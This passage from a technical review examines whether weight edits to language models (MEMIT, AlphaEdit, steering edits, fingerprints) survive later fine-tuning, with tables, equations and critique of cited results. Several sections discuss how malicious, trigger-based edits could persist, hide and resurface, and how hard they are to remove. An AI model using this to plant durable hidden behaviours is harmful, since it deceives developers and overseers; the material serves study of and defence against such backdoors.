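| Model | MEMIT, full fine-tuning | AlphaEdit, full fine-tuning | MEMIT, LoRA or DoRA | AlphaEdit, LoRA or DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 3% | 6% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL | −2% | 73% | 46% | 41% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75% | 74% | 8% | 37% |

(The negative figure means that slightly more edits worked after fine-tuning than before.)

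No training method does the most damage to edits in every model. Full fine-tuning did less damage than LoRA or DoRA in GPT-J but far more in Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's edits may be sturdier because its MLP matrices are larger. That doesn't explain why LoRA and DoRA did more damage to MEMIT edits in GPT-J than in Llama 2.

Llama 2 may have lost some of its edits because of general damage to the model. A CounterFact edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. After full fine-tuning of Llama 2, success was between 47% and 49% in five of six settings, which is close to chance, so the model had neither kept the new answers nor clearly gone back to the old ones. Edited versions of Llama 2 also scored 37% lower on the fine-tuning tasks, on average, than unedited versions after full fine-tuning, compared with 7% lower for GPT-J.

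Unlike Wen and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used standard settings for each training method and did not stop the runs at equal performance. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect how strongly the same settings affected each one. The data also mattered, though less than the model. In five of six comparisons, training on HotpotQA left fewer edits working than training on the commonsense questions, with a gap of up to 14.3 points.

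### AlphaEdit and the null space

Across all zsRE settings in the table, the average loss was about 40% for AlphaEdit and 24% for MEMIT. Cheng and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's larger loss to where it puts its changes.

Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit changes the second matrix of several MLPs, but it limits its changes to directions that ordinary text hardly uses. The editor collects the keys K₀ (the inputs to this matrix) that ordinary text produces and finds the directions in which they have almost no component, called the null space. A matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in those directions:

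W_new = W + ΔP, where PK₀ ≈ 0

Multiplying W_new by K₀ then gives almost exactly what W gave before, so existing facts should keep their values. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FPEdit*, give the solution for a new fact with key k\* and value v\*:

change to W = (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + k\*k\*ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to protect, and the identity matrix I discourages large changes.

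The earlier two-number example shows how AlphaEdit differs from ROME. In that example, W returned every key unchanged, and the edit had to make the key (1, 1) return (1, 6). Suppose that keys from ordinary text always have 0 as their second number. Without its penalty on large changes, AlphaEdit adds 5 times the key's second number to the second number of the output. The key (1, 1) then returns (1, 6), and the key (1, 0) still returns (1, 0), whereas ROME's edit shifted the output for (1, 0) by 1.

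Cheng and colleagues' hypothesis is that fine-tuning can freely write new information into the null space, because changes there don't affect the loss on the training text. The first half of this argument has a problem. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient for W is

gradient = (error in the output) × keyᵀ

If the training text produces only keys such as (1, 0), the gradient for the column that holds the edit is zero, so training leaves the edit intact. Directions that don't affect the loss don't receive updates either. Training can still overwrite the edit if the fine-tuning text uses directions that the original sample did not, or because Adam rescales the update for each weight separately.

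A more plausible version of the hypothesis is that the edited weights survive but the keys change. Fine-tuning earlier layers can change the key that the Space Needle's name produces. If the key shifts from (1, 1) to (1, 0.6), AlphaEdit's change adds only 3 to the output instead of 5. If it shifts to (0.6, 1), the change still adds 5. AlphaEdit's change depends only on the key's second number, which measures the direction that ordinary text doesn't use, and the training loss doesn't keep that number steady. ROME's edit depends on both directions, so it would still add 3.4 after the first shift.

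Even this version can't be a general rule, because some edits stored in the null space have survived later training. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's edits survived LoRA and DoRA slightly better than MEMIT's did. Wang and colleagues also used AlphaEdit's projection to put ten unusual facts into each of four models, then fully fine-tuned the models on general instructions. Between 94% and 100% of the answers survived. In Llama 2 7B, at least 97% did, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's edits to the same model lost about 74% of their success. Wang and colleagues' test was easier, though, because they made far fewer edits and tested them only with the exact prompts they had used for editing.

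### When the edited layers don't change

Cheng and colleagues expected edits to survive if fine-tuning changed only the layers without edits. They tested this on Llama 2 with AlphaEdit and CounterFact, and reported these success rates:

| Layers that fine-tuning could change | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| All | 98.0% | 90.55% |
| Only the edited layers | 66.0% | 57.8% |
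| Only the other layers | 72.0% | 60.3% |

Training only the layers that had not been edited appears to have destroyed many more edits than training every layer. If edits failed only because later training overwrote them, training the unedited layers should have destroyed none. Cheng and colleagues suggest that when fewer layers can change, each must change more, which disrupts edits that depend on several layers working together.

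However, the row for all layers is probably a mistake, because its two scores are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for GPT-2 XL after DoRA. For Llama 2 with the same kind of edits, the main results after training all layers are 48% to 66% with 100 edits and 49% to 57% with 1,000. Those figures give a much less surprising order, in which training every layer does at least as much damage as training only the edited layers, and training only the other layers does the least.

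The paper has other inconsistencies. Two of its tables swap the LoRA and DoRA results, though these results are close enough that the swap hardly affects the averages. The paper also reports that full fine-tuning made 18% of GPT-J's successful AlphaEdit edits fail in one setting, while overall success fell only from 98.9% to 95.9%. These figures conflict because only 1.1% of edits had failed before fine-tuning, too few for new successes to offset the losses.

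The correction does not explain why training only the other layers, which left the edited weights unchanged, still cut success from nearly 100% to 72% or 60%. One plausible reason is that some of those layers came before the edits, so training them changed the inputs to the edited layers, as described above. Layers after the edits could also have changed how they used the edited information, as they seem to have done in Wen and Zhang's cutoff test. Either explanation would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that attention shifts more than the MLPs during fine-tuning.

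The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Wen and Zhang got their best results by training only the last eight layers, far above the edit. This left the edit's inputs and most of the layers that use its output unchanged. Cheng and colleagues trained layers on both sides of the edits. Training the layers before the edits in one run and the layers after them in another would show how much each group affects the edits.

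For someone who wants to remove a malicious edit, training the edited layers is somewhat more effective than training the others, but the model learns its new task less well. With 1,000 edits, its average score on the commonsense tasks was 65.4% after training the edited layers and 72.5% after training the others. Training the edited layers also requires knowing which layers contain the edit.

### An edit can stop working and still be there

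An experiment on a different kind of edit shows that a model's original behavior can return while the changed weights stay in place. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, changed models' weights to strengthen a direction in the activations associated with short answers. In SOLAR-10.7B, this cut the average answer from 126.5 tokens to 72.1. Fine-tuning on general instructions then raised the average to 128.2, eliminating the effect. Yet this fine-tuning undid no more than 0.1% of the edit's strength along that direction in any of the five models tested.

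The same edit kept its full effect in three Llama models, so here too the result depended on the starting model. The edit changed style, and Glass and colleagues did not identify how SOLAR bypassed it. Cheng and colleagues' results for edited facts are compatible with a bypass. Fine-tuning moved activations much further than editing had, in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit's, so it wasn't simply reversing the edit. The edits that survived had also moved activations further to begin with, which suggests that a stronger edit can lose more of its effect before the answer changes.

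In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest what may happen over time. They trained small transformers on an artificial language and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output, but for much longer they could still interpret them in a prompt, and their activations in response to those rules stayed much the same.

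The two kinds of forgetting depended differently on the learning rate, η. Adam makes each update about the same size, so t updates in a consistent direction move a weight by about η × t. If the updates vary at random, they partly cancel and move it by only about η × √t. At a third of the learning rate, the same change should therefore take 3 times as many steps if the updates are consistent and 9 times as many if they vary at random. In the experiments, forgetting in the models' output matched the first pattern, and forgetting in their activations matched the second.

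A model trained on English and French behaved similarly when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it only on English. It stopped writing French in well under 100 steps, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only later. Before that deterioration began, the model could recover its French almost immediately.

These were abilities from pretraining, so the result may not apply to a fact that an editor has written into a few matrices. If it does, a malicious edit could disappear from a model's answers early in fine-tuning and return with later training, as knowledge sometimes does after unlearning. Wen and Zhang, as well as Cheng and colleagues, counted an edit as lost when the model stopped giving the edited answer, so their results can't rule this out. A better test would be to train the model briefly on related facts and then ask again.

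### Edits designed to last

Some recent methods aim to make edits more durable. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) addresses damage from further editing, and reports improved results on the earliest edits after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. *ForgetBench* (2026) also retests old edits as new ones accumulate, and notes that earlier work provides little information about how individual edits fade with age. Neither test shows whether an edit would survive ordinary fine-tuning.

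Another approach looks for edits that still work if the weights move a little. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) does this by minimizing the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights θ:

minimize over θ: the largest value of loss(θ + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

This should help against small random changes to the weights, but fine-tuning can make larger, more consistent ones. The same principle has worked for knowledge from pretraining. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models pretrained this way forgot less for a given amount of new learning in fine-tuning. Higher learning rates in pretraining had a similar benefit. How well old knowledge survives can therefore depend on how the starting model was trained, even if its facts are in the same layers.

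Wang and colleagues report the strongest results for edits surviving fine-tuning. They use edits as fingerprints, which are secret prompts and answers that let a developer recognize a copy of its model. For example, one edit makes the model answer "MICROSOFT" to the prompt "MODEL OWNER". They change the MLPs in layers 4 to 8 in most models, and calculate each key from the exact prompt alone, whereas ROME averages over many contexts. On average, 98.3% of the answers survived full fine-tuning and 99.6% survived LoRA.

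Editing may not be what makes these fingerprints durable. When Wang and colleagues taught models the same fingerprints by ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave the right answer 72.8% of the time at first and 78.0% after full fine-tuning on other data. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the answers less reliably than editing did, but later training did not erase them. Models may easily retain answers to short, unusual prompts that resemble nothing in the later data.

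Wang and colleagues found a limit to the fingerprints' durability when they averaged the weights of the edited Llama 2 7B with those of its chat version, which scales the edit by the edited model's share of the mix. When the edited model made up 80% of the mix, 99% of the answers survived, but at 70%, only 58% did. This sharp drop fits the idea that an edit can lose some strength before it fails.

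One method for erasing fingerprints without knowing what they are trains the model on deliberately mismatched prompts and answers. After 50 passes through that data, Llama 2 still gave 77% of the secret answers. A malicious edit made the same way as the fingerprints might be just as hard to remove for someone who didn't know which prompt triggered it.
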